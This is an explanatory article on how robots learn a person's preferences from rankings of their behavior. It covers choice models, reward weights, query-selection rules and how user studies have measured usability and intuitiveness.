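# Teaching robots by ranking their behavior: user studies in physical and social tasks

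## How a robot learns what a person wants from rankings

Preference-based reward learning is a group of methods for fitting a robot's behavior to one person's preferences. The robot performs several versions of a behavior, the person picks the best one or ranks them, and an algorithm infers from the answers what the person cares about. Researchers have applied it to robot arms, simulated cars, delivery robots and small tabletop robots that communicate by gesture.

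A robot arm can hand someone a cup by moving it quickly and close to the person's body, slowly in a wide arc, or in some way between the two. All three motions deliver the cup, but people may prefer different ones. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one user who wants an item as quickly as possible and another who prefers more cautious motions. A programmer cannot know in advance which preference a user will have, so the arm performs all three handovers and the person ranks them from best to worst. The algorithm then has to use that ranking to predict how the person would judge handovers the arm has not shown yet.

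### Trajectories, features and weights

Each of the three handovers is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that makes up one complete robot behavior. For an arm, a state is usually the position of every joint at one moment, and an action is a change to those positions. The definition also covers sequences of images or sound frequencies, so a robot's way of speaking can be a trajectory too. A query is the set of trajectories that the person sees at one time.

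In the experiments of Dennler and colleagues, a handover consists of 50 joint states with six numbers each, or 300 numbers in all. A handful of rankings is far too little to learn how each number affects a person's preferences. The algorithm therefore works with features, a short list of numbers that describes the trajectory. An engineer can design the features by hand. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm carried coffee across a cluttered table, and the four features were the length of the path and the number of its points that lay over fruit, over accessories and over electronics. A neural network can also learn features from a collection of trajectories. Dennler and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original. It reduced each handover to four unnamed numbers, which the person doing the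 ranking never sees.

A reward function is a rule that scores each trajectory by how much a given person would like it. Nearly all the work on rankings in robotics gives it the same simple form, a weighted sum:

R = w · features = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

The numbers w₁, w₂ and so on are the preference weights, which the robot has to estimate. In the coffee task, Tung and colleagues set the weights at −0.1 for fruit, −0.1 for accessories, −2.0 for electronics and −1.0 for path length. These weights describe somebody who minds the cup passing over a laptop twenty times as much as over an apple, and who also prefers shorter paths.

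Dennler and colleagues defend the weighted sum, which looks crude, by saying that its features can be as complicated as one likes. That is true, but the features must then capture whatever the sum can't. If speed is a feature, a positive weight means that faster is always better, and no weight can describe a person who likes a medium speed. Describing that person requires another feature, such as the distance from medium speed. Dennler and colleagues also treat linearity as an assumption that real people may violate.

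### From an order to an estimate

Suppose people never made mistakes. Then a preference for trajectory A over trajectory B would mean that A has the higher reward, and the algorithm could discard every set of weights that gives B the higher one. One careless click would then throw out the truth for good. The standard remedy is a model of noisy choice, which treats the better option as the likelier pick and no more than that. Under the Luce-Shepard model, the probability that a person picks option i from a query is

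P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (sum of exp(R) over all the options in the query).

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the better option has a 73 percent chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88 percent chance. Adding ten points to every trajectory's reward changes none of these probabilities, so rankings cannot reveal the absolute level of someone's rewards, however many are collected. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) also describes a version with an extra parameter that multiplies all the rewards. A high value represents a person who chooses very consistently, and zero represents one who picks at random.

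The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person ranking three handovers first picks the best, then the better of the remaining two. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. When there are only two options, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes.

Suppose each of the three handovers has two features, speed and clearance (the distance between the cup and the person's body), each on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppose also that the robot considers only two hypotheses about the person. Either only clearance matters, so the weights for speed and clearance are (0, 1), or only speed matters, and the weights are (1, 0).

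| Handover | Speed | Clearance | Reward if only clearance matters | Reward if only speed matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: slow, wide arc | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second: in between | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third: fast, close | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The person ranks the first handover best, the second next and the third last. If only clearance matters, the person chooses the first handover out of three with probability e² / (e² + e + 1), or about .67, and then the second over the third with probability .73, so the probability of the full ranking is about .49. If only speed matters, the two probabilities are .09 and .27, and the probability of the full ranking is about .02.

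Under Bayes' rule, the new belief in each hypothesis is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the observed ranking under that hypothesis. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, this single ranking moves the odds to about 95 to 5 in favor of clearance. If the person had only named a favorite, the odds would be 88 to 12, so the second choice added information. If the person had put the first handover on top but swapped the other two, the odds would be 73 to 27, and the algorithm would not have to decide whether the swap was a mistake.

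A ranking of three items implies three pairwise comparisons, and an algorithm can treat them as if the person had made each one separately. In the example, this shortcut gives a different answer, about 98 to 2. The extra confidence comes from counting one ranking as three independent judgments. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* describes splitting a ranking this way as keeping the data but losing its joint structure.

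A real system considers every possible set of weights. It starts from a broad prior; Tung and colleagues used a uniform one. The resulting belief can have an irregular shape, so the system stores it as a large sample of weight vectors. After each ranking, the system updates the belief and shows a new query, which it may choose to get an informative answer. The update assumes that successive rankings are independent once the weights are fixed. In the handover example, a second identical ranking would raise the odds to about 400 to 1. Those odds would be too high if the person misread both queries in the same way.

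The method also assumes a single set of weights. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf for cooked meals has a little room, and the toy shelf has plenty. Two members of a household may rank the results in opposite ways, and one person may want different things at different times, as when a timid driver is late. When Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of people with different weights and pooled each pair's answers, a model with one set of weights did not improve over 15 rankings, while a model with two sets did. Pairwise comparisons can fail to separate such a mixture, no matter how many comparisons people make. The mathematical guarantee they rely on for two sets of weights requires rankings of six trajectories, which is a lot for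 a person to watch and remember.

### Estimating a reward function, or only searching

The methods described so far use rankings explicitly, to estimate a reward function. In an influential early example from robotics, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) learned reward weights for a simulated car from comparisons of two trajectories.

The implicit use skips the estimate and feeds the order straight into a search method, usually CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy). CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess, and the person ranks them. It then moves the center of the distribution toward the top-ranked candidates, stretches the distribution in directions that look promising, and draws again. It uses only each candidate's position in the ranking. *Optimizing Algorithms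 From Pairwise User Preferences* (Keselman, Shih and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for a batch of three in which the top candidate gets a weight of .69, the middle one 0 and the last one −.41, no matter how strongly the person preferred one to the next. (These weights apply to candidates and are unrelated to preference weights.) More generally, *cmaes* (2024), which describes a software library for the method, notes that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the search unchanged. This suits human teachers, who can give an order far more easily than a score.

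Keselman and colleagues built their version, SortCMA, because they doubted that a reward function can always capture what people want. In one test, they used it to tune a depth camera with 35 adjustable settings and no correct image to compare against. The user chose the better of two results at a time, a sorting algorithm turned the choices into a ranking, and CMA-ES proposed the next batch of settings. After about half an hour, the camera resolved edges that its factory settings had blurred or filled in. In simulations, SortCMA also converged when a fixed share of the comparisons were reversed.

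The search produces a good candidate and little else. A reward function can score trajectories the person has never seen, including ones in a room with different furniture, and the robot can use the belief around it to judge how much to trust the score. But this approach depends on the choice model and the weighted sum, which the search does not need. Candidates in the search tend to become more similar because they come from one cloud, which makes them harder for people to compare. SortCMA let users hand a choice to a simple automatic rule when two results looked alike, and in the later rounds they did this nearly half the time. CMA-ES-IG, the method that Dennler and colleagues propose, uses the same ranking both to learn a reward function and to guide the search.

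### Why rankings for people who are not experts

The older way to teach a robot is to demonstrate the task. Sadigh and colleagues argued that people find it difficult to move an arm with many joints through the motion they have in mind, or to perform an aggressive driving maneuver for the robot to copy. They argued that people also find it difficult to assign a numerical reward to a motion. Ranking requires no demonstrations, numerical rewards or programming from the person. Myers and colleagues add that people's demonstrations often don't match their own preferences, but that people can reliably compare two trajectories.

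Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from preferences alone very inefficient because each answer carries little information. A choice between two trajectories yields at most one bit. Ranking three trajectories picks out one of six possible orders, which yields at most 2.6 bits, and ranking six yields at most 9.5 bits, but the person has to watch every trajectory first.

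In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that ranking is accessible to users at every level of expertise with robots. The premise is reasonable, but it concerns only the expertise people need beforehand. They could still find ranking tedious or confusing, and user studies are needed to find out whether they do.

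### Measuring what the robot has learned

The alignment score, one of three measures of success that recur in this literature, is the cosine similarity between the estimated and true preference weights, averaged over the robot's current belief. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the direction of the weights, not their size. In the handover example, if the person cares only about clearance, the score is .5 before the ranking, because the robot places half its belief on the correct weights and half on weights that score zero. After the ranking, the score is about .95.

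Regret is the reward lost by acting on the estimated preference instead of the true one. If the robot wrongly concludes that only speed matters, it performs the third handover, which is worth 0 to this person, instead of the first, which is worth 2, so its regret is 2. A robot can have zero regret even when its alignment score is imperfect. With weights of .6 for speed and .8 for clearance, its alignment score is only .8, but it still picks the first of these three handovers.

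Query quality is the average true reward of the trajectories shown in a query, which is 1 here. It measures how much the person likes the behavior they see during teaching. A robot can have an accurate estimate of what the person wants and still show them handovers they dislike.

Alignment, regret and query quality can be calculated only if the true weights are known. In a simulation, the researcher invents those weights. Real people cannot list theirs, and if they could, the robot would not need to ask them anything. The simulated people of Dennler and colleagues choose according to the same kind of model that the algorithm uses to interpret their choices, so a high alignment score shows that the method works for people whose choices follow that model exactly.

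A real person's true reward weights are unknown, so researchers have checked what the robot learned in several other ways, none of them a full substitute. Tung and colleagues told their 25 participants which preference to act on, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so they could compare the learned rewards with a known answer. This tests whether the method can recover an assigned preference, but it depends on people sticking to the assignment, and Tung and colleagues suspect that a few did not. Myers and colleagues set aside the last ten rankings from each session and checked how probable the learned model made them. Bıyık and colleagues showed participants two trajectories, each the best according to a different learned reward function, and asked which suited them better. Dennler and colleagues used questionnaires about how much the robot had seemed to adapt and how easy it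 had been to teach. Those answers record the experience of teaching, and a robot could score well on them with a poor estimate of the weights.

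## How usability and intuitiveness have been measured

In their 2024 study, Dennler and colleagues had each participant teach a robot for five minutes with one method of choosing queries, fill in a questionnaire, and repeat the process with two other methods. On the questionnaire, participants rated eight statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 8 (strongly agree). Four statements measured perceived ease of use and four perceived behavioral adaptation. The score for each measure was the average of its four ratings.

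### Ease of use and perceived adaptation

The ease-of-use statements are that teaching the robot is clear and understandable, that it takes little mental effort, that the robot is easy to teach, and that it is easy to get the robot to do what one wants. The last statement mixes effort with success, so someone who finds ranking effortless but never sees a handover they like might reject it and agree with the other three.

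Dennler and colleagues adapted these statements from a scale that Venkatesh and Davis published in 2000. The scale belongs to the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people take up new software at work. In the model, people's intention to use a system depends mainly on whether they believe it is useful and easy to use. Venkatesh and Davis tested an extended version of the model in four longitudinal field studies, questioning the same employees more than once as they got used to a new system.

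That history is a reason to trust the wording and to expect some connection between perceived ease and later use. It doesn't show that a ranking method with a higher score will have more users. The employees had real work to do with the software, while study participants use the robot for only a few minutes in a laboratory. Dennler and colleagues describe ease of use and perceived adaptation as key factors in whether people use a system, but their questionnaire doesn't cover usefulness, the other belief in the model.

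The adaptation statements come from Lee, Park and Song (2005), who studied whether people can perceive a robot as a developing creature. All four end with "over time because of my interaction with it". The statement about the robot's behavior is neutral, while those about its skills, competence and intelligence describe an improvement. A robot whose teaching made it drift toward handovers that the person disliked would therefore get a low score, even though it had changed. A robot can also learn a great deal and score low if it keeps showing motions that the person doesn't like.

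Other researchers write their own questions. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), participants rated on five-point scales how fast the robot adapted, whether they noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their trust. They also had to state how many iterations the robot took to adapt, which presupposes that it adapted.

### Whether the items belong together

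Averaging four ratings makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variation in people's total scores with the variation in each item. For k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total).

Alpha is 0 if the answers to different items are unrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. It is 1 if everyone who agrees with one item agrees just as strongly with the others.

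In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) had ten people teach a robot arm by comparing two motions at a time, then rate five pairs of statements on a seven-point scale. They treated a pair as reliable if its alpha was above .7. The last column below gives the average inter-item correlation that each alpha implies if the items have equal variances.

| Scale | Items | Alpha | Implied correlation |
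|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (Dennler and colleagues) | 4 | .89 | .67 |
| Behavioral adaptation (Dennler and colleagues) | 4 | .97 | .89 |
| Easy (Habibian and colleagues) | 2 | .85 | .74 |
| Improve (Habibian and colleagues) | 2 | .25 | .14 |

The "improve" scale paired a statement that the robot learned from the person's answers and improved with a statement that it kept asking things it seemed to know already. Habibian and colleagues reverse-scored the second statement, although a robot can improve and still ask redundant questions. They suspected that participants had read the statements in different ways. They plotted the scores but ran no statistical tests on them.

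A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale measures what it is meant to measure. The four adaptation statements share most of their words, so an alpha of .97 may mean that participants reported one general impression of the robot four times. All eight of Dennler and colleagues' statements are also positive, so a participant who tends to agree with everything will raise both the scores and the alphas. Habibian and colleagues guarded against this by pairing each positive statement with a negative one. The tendency matters less in a within-subjects study, where it raises each person's ratings of every method by about the same amount.

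### Judging one query at a time

Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7 after every query, because a questionnaire at the end of a session can't show which queries were hard. Each participant answered 15 queries from each of two selection methods, mixed in random order, without knowing which method had produced which query. Tung and colleagues later reused the statement word for word. The rating measures only part of how easy a robot is to teach. A robot that kept repeating one obvious question would score well because the question is easy to answer.

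Bıyık and colleagues also asked participants, as a yes-or-no question, whether they could tell the options apart. The answer helps explain a low rating. Two handovers may look identical to the participant, in which case the robot should have chosen motions that differed more. Or the participant may see the difference but like both equally, in which case larger differences of the same kind might not help.

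Habibian and colleagues let participants answer "I don't know" instead of choosing. The share of these answers measures difficulty without a questionnaire, but it doesn't separate options that look alike from options that are equally good. Some participants were also unsure which part to judge when one motion carried a dish at the right height but failed to stack it, and the other stacked it but carried it at the wrong height. People also differ in how readily they admit to being unsure. Bıyık and colleagues required participants to choose every time, so guesses were recorded the same way as other answers.

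### Effort, time and the number of questions

NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire, has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), a study of people steering robot arms remotely, used a 21-point scale for each and added up the averages. The total was 53.9 for searching for an object and 76.9 for stacking a tower. The totals alone don't show that physical demand barely differed between the tasks (11.1 and 11.8) while temporal demand doubled from 6.0 to 12.2. People who sit and rank motions are almost certain to rate physical demand low, so that rating is of little use for evaluating the method.

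The totals are also hard to compare between studies. Average mental demand ranged from 9.3 to 13.2 in the RoboTurk study, while Tung and colleagues report median workloads between 1.83 and 2.67 for their three methods. The two studies evidently scored the form differently, so the gap doesn't show that comparing motions is several times easier than steering an arm.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, measured workload with NASA-TLX and recorded the total time spent on the task. Participants watched videos, and the experimenters told them that the robot ran on pre-recorded logic, to make them less likely to give the answers researchers might hope for. In the pairwise-comparison condition, participants judged every possible pair of configurations, so their workload and time depended on the number of pairs as well as the difficulty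 of each comparison. A robot that selected a few useful pairs might have done much better on both measures.

Session time also includes the time the computer takes to generate queries. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the software took about 45 seconds to generate each query, and several participants complained about the wait. Dennler and colleagues' methods all took less than a second. In *PECAN* (2024), Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey compared pairwise choices with an interface in which people click on a point to set a robot's style. They left total time out of the comparison because the click interface responds at once, while the pairwise method has to compute its queries during the session.

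Dennler and colleagues fixed the teaching time, so it could not be an outcome measure, but it limited how much teaching people could do. Each query showed three motions, and a handover lasted 9 seconds and a gesture about 5. Someone who watched every motion once and spent no time thinking could submit at most about 11 handover rankings or 20 gesture rankings in five minutes.

The number of questions measures usability only if it can vary with the person. Tung and colleagues fixed it at six per task, and Habibian and colleagues fixed it at eight in their first study. Bıyık and colleagues derived a rule that stops the questions when the expected information from every available question is less than a penalty the designer sets for asking it, but the number then depends on that penalty. Nemlekar and colleagues counted attempts as participants kept clicking or comparing until a simulated car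 came within 15 km/h of an assigned speed and 5 feet of an assigned following distance. A click and a comparison each involve one decision, as they point out, but a comparison requires watching two trajectories first.

### Better than another method, or good enough

Participants in Dennler and colleagues' study tried all three methods on one robot, then ranked them from worst (0) to best (2). A forced ranking can pick up differences that disappear when people give every method a 6, but it doesn't show how large those differences are or whether people liked any of the methods. Participants also used each method for a different task, such as handing over a marker, a cup or a spoon, so a person's ranking may partly reflect which method was paired with an awkward object. Randomizing the methods evens this out across a large group, but less reliably across the 14 people in this study.

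People may prefer a teaching method without finding it easier to use. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, participants preferred a method that combined demonstrations with comparisons over one that used demonstrations alone. They also judged the robot trained with the combined method to be better at the task, but they did not rate that method as significantly easier to use (p = .297).

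These comparisons don't show whether even the winning method is good enough for people who have never taught a robot. Judging that requires a score with an outside standard, such as the System Usability Scale. Users rate its ten statements, which *RoboPlayground* (2026) reproduces, from 1 to 5, and the ratings yield a score from 0 to 100. *RoboBlockly Studio* (2026), a study of block programming with a robot, gives 68 as the industry benchmark. One of the statements is about needing a technical person's support to use the system, which bears directly on whether non-experts can manage. The ease-of-use scale has no similar item.

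At least one study of preference learning, *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), used this scale. Its 31 participants drew traffic rules on a map for a simulated transport robot and then chose between pairs of routes for up to 20 rounds. The mean score was 69 and the median was 75, with two outliers pulling the mean down. The mean is just above the general benchmark but below the average of 75 that the paper cites for graphical interfaces. Participants rated the whole system, including the drawing of rules, so the score can't be attributed to the comparisons alone. Also, 24 of the 31 belonged to an engineering faculty, so the sample doesn't represent the general public well.

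### Easy and intuitive

Dennler and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that users found their algorithm more intuitive. None of the eight statements contains the word "intuitive", and the closest is about whether teaching was clear and understandable, so the claim must be based on the ease-of-use and adaptation scores. *Improving User Specifications* similarly used the System Usability Scale, self-ratings and comments to test whether users found the system "intuitive and efficient".

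The follow-up by Dennler and colleagues (2025) begins by calling ranking an intuitive technique. Comparing three ways of choosing queries could not establish this, because participants used ranking with all three.

PECAN's questionnaire has separate scales for "Easy" and "Intuitive". The "Easy" items are about how easy or challenging it was to personalize the robot's motion. Two of the four "Intuitive" items use the word "intuitive", and the other two are about understanding how moving a slider changed the motion. The "Intuitive" scale had an alpha of .94. Nemlekar and colleagues also tested this understanding by observing behavior. Participants used the slider with a simulated preview on two tasks, then had to reach a given style on a third task without the preview. If they had understood the slider, they should have needed few attempts on the real arm.

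This is a more useful idea of intuitiveness, because a person can find an action easy without knowing what it will do. Dragging three handovers into order is easy, for example, even if the next three seem unrelated to the answer. A comparable test for ranking would have people predict how the next query will change before they see it. In PECAN's own studies, though, whenever scores on one of the two scales differed between methods, scores on the other did too, so there is no evidence yet that the distinction changes which method does better.

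### Feeling successful and being successful

Habibian and colleagues played back the motion the robot had learned and asked participants whether it matched their preferences. This comes closer to measuring success than asking about the teaching does, because participants judge the result, although one good motion doesn't guarantee that the robot learned good weights.

In a second study with ten new participants, Habibian and colleagues let people decide after each question whether the robot was ready to work on its own, up to a limit of twelve questions. They compared that decision with the point at which the robot's regret fell below 0.2, since stopping too early would leave the robot badly taught and stopping too late would waste the person's time. With one method, participants answered all twelve questions, although the robot had typically learned the task after two to four. Regret can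 only be measured against a stable preference, and one participant changed their mind so often that nobody could tell when the robot was ready.

Self-ratings can also miss real changes in what people ask for. In *Improving User Specifications*, participants rated from 1 to 10 how well they had specified the robot's behavior. The average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 as they drew the rules, compared routes and steered the robot. Yet all but one accepted at least one route that departed from their own rules. The robot's trips took an average of 1.81 times as long under the original rules as with no rules, and 1.55 times as long after the comparisons.

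Assigning participants a target gives the firmest check on usability. Nemlekar and colleagues measured the distance between the driving style they had assigned and the one the participant achieved, which can identify participants who enjoyed the interface but missed the target. But these participants were teaching somebody else's preference, which had been spelled out for them, while people at home may have to work out what they like as they teach. Bıyık and colleagues gave a milder form of help by having participants rank the features in plain words before the first query, to keep their answers consistent. This probably made the participants better teachers.

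### Ratings after a few minutes

Most of the ratings in these studies come from people using a system for the first time. In *Improving User Specifications*, ten participants had used the system once before. They gave it an average score of 70, compared with 68 from the 21 newcomers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Practice seems to have mattered more in *PECAN*. Ten people without practice rated the click interface and pairwise choices similarly for ease and intuitiveness. Ten others, who had practiced with each for ten minutes, rated the click interface clearly higher on both. The practiced group was also younger and had four target styles instead of one, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Still, a questionnaire after five minutes could favor the method that is easiest to learn, even if people would prefer a different one after a few hours.

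## Choosing comparisons that people can answer

A person will answer only so many questions, so the robot should avoid pairs that teach it little. Researchers therefore use an algorithm that scores many possible questions against the robot's current belief about the preference weights and shows the person the highest-scoring one. If the score doesn't account for the person's ability to answer, the algorithm can choose a question that nobody could answer.

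Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to find out how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. The preferred speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 m/s. The robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, because a correct answer would rule out half the range. But people can't see the difference between these speeds, so they will guess, and the robot will learn almost nothing.

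A choice between 2 and 8 m/s would have been easier and would have cut the range at the same point. If people pick whichever speed is closer to their ideal, this choice also separates those who prefer less than 5 m/s from those who prefer more. If the reward drops by 1 for every m/s away from the ideal, then under the model of noisy choice, people would pick the better of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s at most 55 percent of the time. Someone whose ideal is 4 m/s would pick 2 over 8 m/s 88 percent of the time.

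### Volume removal and identical options

Volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017, picks the query whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the robot's belief about the weights. After an answer, the robot multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the chance of that answer under those weights. The volume removed is the total probability lost in this step. Because choices are noisy, an answer doesn't rule out any weights completely.

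Let Pᵢ be the probability of answer i, averaged over the robot's belief. Answer i removes 1 − Pᵢ on average and occurs with probability Pᵢ, so a query with K options has an expected volume removal of

P₁(1 − P₁) + … + P_K(1 − P_K) = 1 − (P₁² + … + P_K²).

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/K, when they are all equal. The score therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/K, which is .5 for a pair. If the robot shows K copies of the same trajectory, the person can only guess, so each answer has probability 1/K and the score reaches this maximum. A question that teaches the robot nothing is therefore an optimal solution for volume removal, as Bıyık and colleagues proved.

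The rule had still worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization. The search usually stops at a query that scores higher than similar queries but isn't the best overall, and such a query may be informative.

### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Information gain, the rule they propose instead, is the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. It can be rewritten as

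information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. An answer that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would be even if the robot knew the weights. A query scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

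In the earlier handover example, the robot considers two equally likely hypotheses: the person cares only about clearance or only about speed. The table compares three pairs.

| Pair | Chance of picking the first option if only clearance matters | Same chance if only speed matters | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same handover twice | .50 | .50 | .5 | 0 bits |
| Slow, wide arc against fast, close | .88 | .12 | .5 | .47 bits |
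| An ideal pair that splits the hypotheses cleanly | 1 | 0 | .5 | 1 bit |

In all three rows, the robot gives each answer a 50 percent chance, so volume removal can't tell the pairs apart. The robot's uncertainty is also 1 bit in every row. With identical handovers, the person's uncertainty is 1 bit too, and nothing is left after the subtraction. With the clean split, the person's uncertainty is 0. (The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the weights, which would give the clean split a volume removal score of 0. The formula that Bıyık and colleagues use for computation squares the averages, as here. The bound is the same either way.)

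Under the same assumptions as before, choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s in the plate example gives about 0.007 bits of information, while choosing between 2 and 8 m/s gives about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

Both rules choose one query at a time because planning the best sequence is computationally intractable. The 2019 paper claimed that, with information gain, this approach was guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. The proof doesn't apply when questions depend on earlier answers, so the journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, withdraws the claim, and the case for information gain rests on experiments.

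In simulations with 100 random sets of weights, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially to the early queries, before the robot had narrowed down the weights. But they made only slightly fewer mistakes than with random queries, so avoiding the hard questions that volume removal selects accounted for much of the difference in how easy the two methods' queries were to answer.

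### The study with people

Bıyık and colleagues then compared the two rules in user studies on three tasks. In Driver, a simulated car shared a road with another car, and in Tosser, a simulated robot threw a capsule toward baskets. Fifteen people (eight women and seven men) took part in these simulations. Another twelve (six women and six men) watched a real Fetch robot reach for a target near an obstacle. The researchers simplified the Fetch task by dropping speed as a feature and having the arm move directly to its final position.

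Participants answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, and rated how easy each question was after answering it. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three environments (p < .005). The p-value is only a rough guide because the researchers used a two-sample t-test, which does not account for the same people rating both sets of questions.

Participants also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart. This difference was significant in Driver (p < .05) and Tosser (p < .005) but not on the Fetch, the only physical robot in the study.

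At the end of both simulations, participants preferred the trajectory based on what the robot had learned through information gain to the one based on volume removal (p < .05 in each). They rated how much they agreed that trajectory A matched their preferences better than trajectory B. A was the information-gain trajectory, so a general tendency to agree would have favored it. The researchers skipped this test on the Fetch because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long.

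The study shows that people find questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal, but it included no randomly chosen questions for comparison.

A method that selects comparisons by information gain can also only choose among the trajectories it is given. Two of the three methods Tung and colleagues tested selected comparisons this way. One chose from random movements, which did not have to reach the goal. The other, CRED, generated each candidate by finding the best trajectory for one plausible set of weights. On the seven-point ease item, the median rating was 4.5 for the random movements and 6.0 for CRED, a significant difference.

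This exposes a weakness in the formula's second term. The choice model predicts the person's uncertainty only from differences in reward, but two aimless movements may have very different rewards and still be confusing to watch. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only as well as its model of the person.

### Letting people say "about equal"

People who see no difference between two options can give a more useful answer than a guess. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" option for pairs, using a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. The probability of picking option 1 becomes

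P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁)),

and the probability of picking option 2 has the same form with the rewards swapped. The remaining probability goes to "about equal". If δ is 1 and the rewards are equal, the person says "about equal" 46 percent of the time and picks each option 27 percent of the time. If the rewards differ by 2, the person picks the better option 73 percent of the time, says "about equal" 22 percent of the time and picks the worse option 5 percent of the time. In a forced choice, the person would pick the worse option 12 percent of the time.

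In the simulations, the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers under both rules. With it, a pair of identical trajectories is no longer an optimal query for volume removal. "About equal" answers were also informative because they indicate that two rewards are close, and learning was slower in three of the four tasks when the algorithm discarded them. The option still helped when the algorithm was not given each simulated user's threshold.

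Bıyık and colleagues tested the option to say that trajectories seem equal only with simulated users. Their study with people forced a choice, so it's unknown how often people would use the option. Some might choose it to avoid thinking, and their answers would be wrongly counted as evidence that the rewards are close. The option is also more complicated with three or more trajectories, because the person has to specify which ones seem equal. Dennler and colleagues mention choice models that allow ties, but their participants had to put all three trajectories in order.

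### When to stop asking

Under Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule, the robot stops asking questions when every available question costs more than the information it is expected to provide is worth. The proof relies on the overlap in information between answers. If every available question is worth less than its cost, a series of them must be worth less than its total cost too. But this argument treats the later questions as fixed in advance. An answer could make a previously useless question valuable, so the robot might stop too early.

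The cost can be the same for every query or depend on how hard the query is to interpret. In one version, the cost is lower when the two options differ much more in one feature than in the others. Two handovers that differ mainly in speed would have a lower cost than two that differ equally in speed and clearance, because the person doesn't have to weigh speed against clearance.

A person's time or patience is hard to express in bits. Bıyık and colleagues chose a value by simulating 100 users and finding where the alignment score leveled off. They then tested the rule on 100 other simulated users, and it stopped close to the best point. They didn't test it with people, who might get tired well before the score levels off.

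### Asking which feature mattered

A choice between two trajectories doesn't reveal why the person made it. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people chose between two simulated driving maneuvers, then named which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference. The model assumes that people are most likely to name the feature whose difference between the trajectories, multiplied by its weight, is largest. If a person names lane position when two maneuvers differ a lot in speed but only slightly in lane position, the robot learns that lane position must have a large weight.

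Ten students answered 20 queries of this type and 20 plain comparisons. They then compared the best trajectories under the two learned reward functions in ten new driving situations, and chose the trajectory from the function learned with feature questions 74 percent of the time. Each query with a feature question collected two answers instead of one, so the result doesn't show that this method makes better use of people's time.

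The feature questions may also have made the comparisons easier. In a pilot with a few users, Basu and colleagues estimated how consistently people chose. The estimates imply that for a reward difference of 1, people picked the better trajectory about 83 percent of the time with plain comparisons and more than 99 percent of the time with feature questions. Participants in the main study also felt that naming features helped them compare. But the algorithm had selected pairs that differed in only a few features, and that alone could explain the improvement.

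People also need a way to skip a feature question. In simulation, allowing "I don't know" improved learning. But when Basu and colleagues built these skips into query selection, learning was worse than with no skips at all. They suspected that volume removal worked poorly with the more realistic user model.

Feature questions require features that people can name, so they would not work with those that Dennler and colleagues' network learned from handovers.

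The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports that one participant in an earlier Fetch study, which used volume removal, found it tricky to work out what the queries were about and wished the robot would explain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested such a cue with 12 participants, who taught a simulated arm to carry coffee by answering queries chosen for information gain. In some conditions, participants first read a note naming the uncertain feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and were asked to focus on it.

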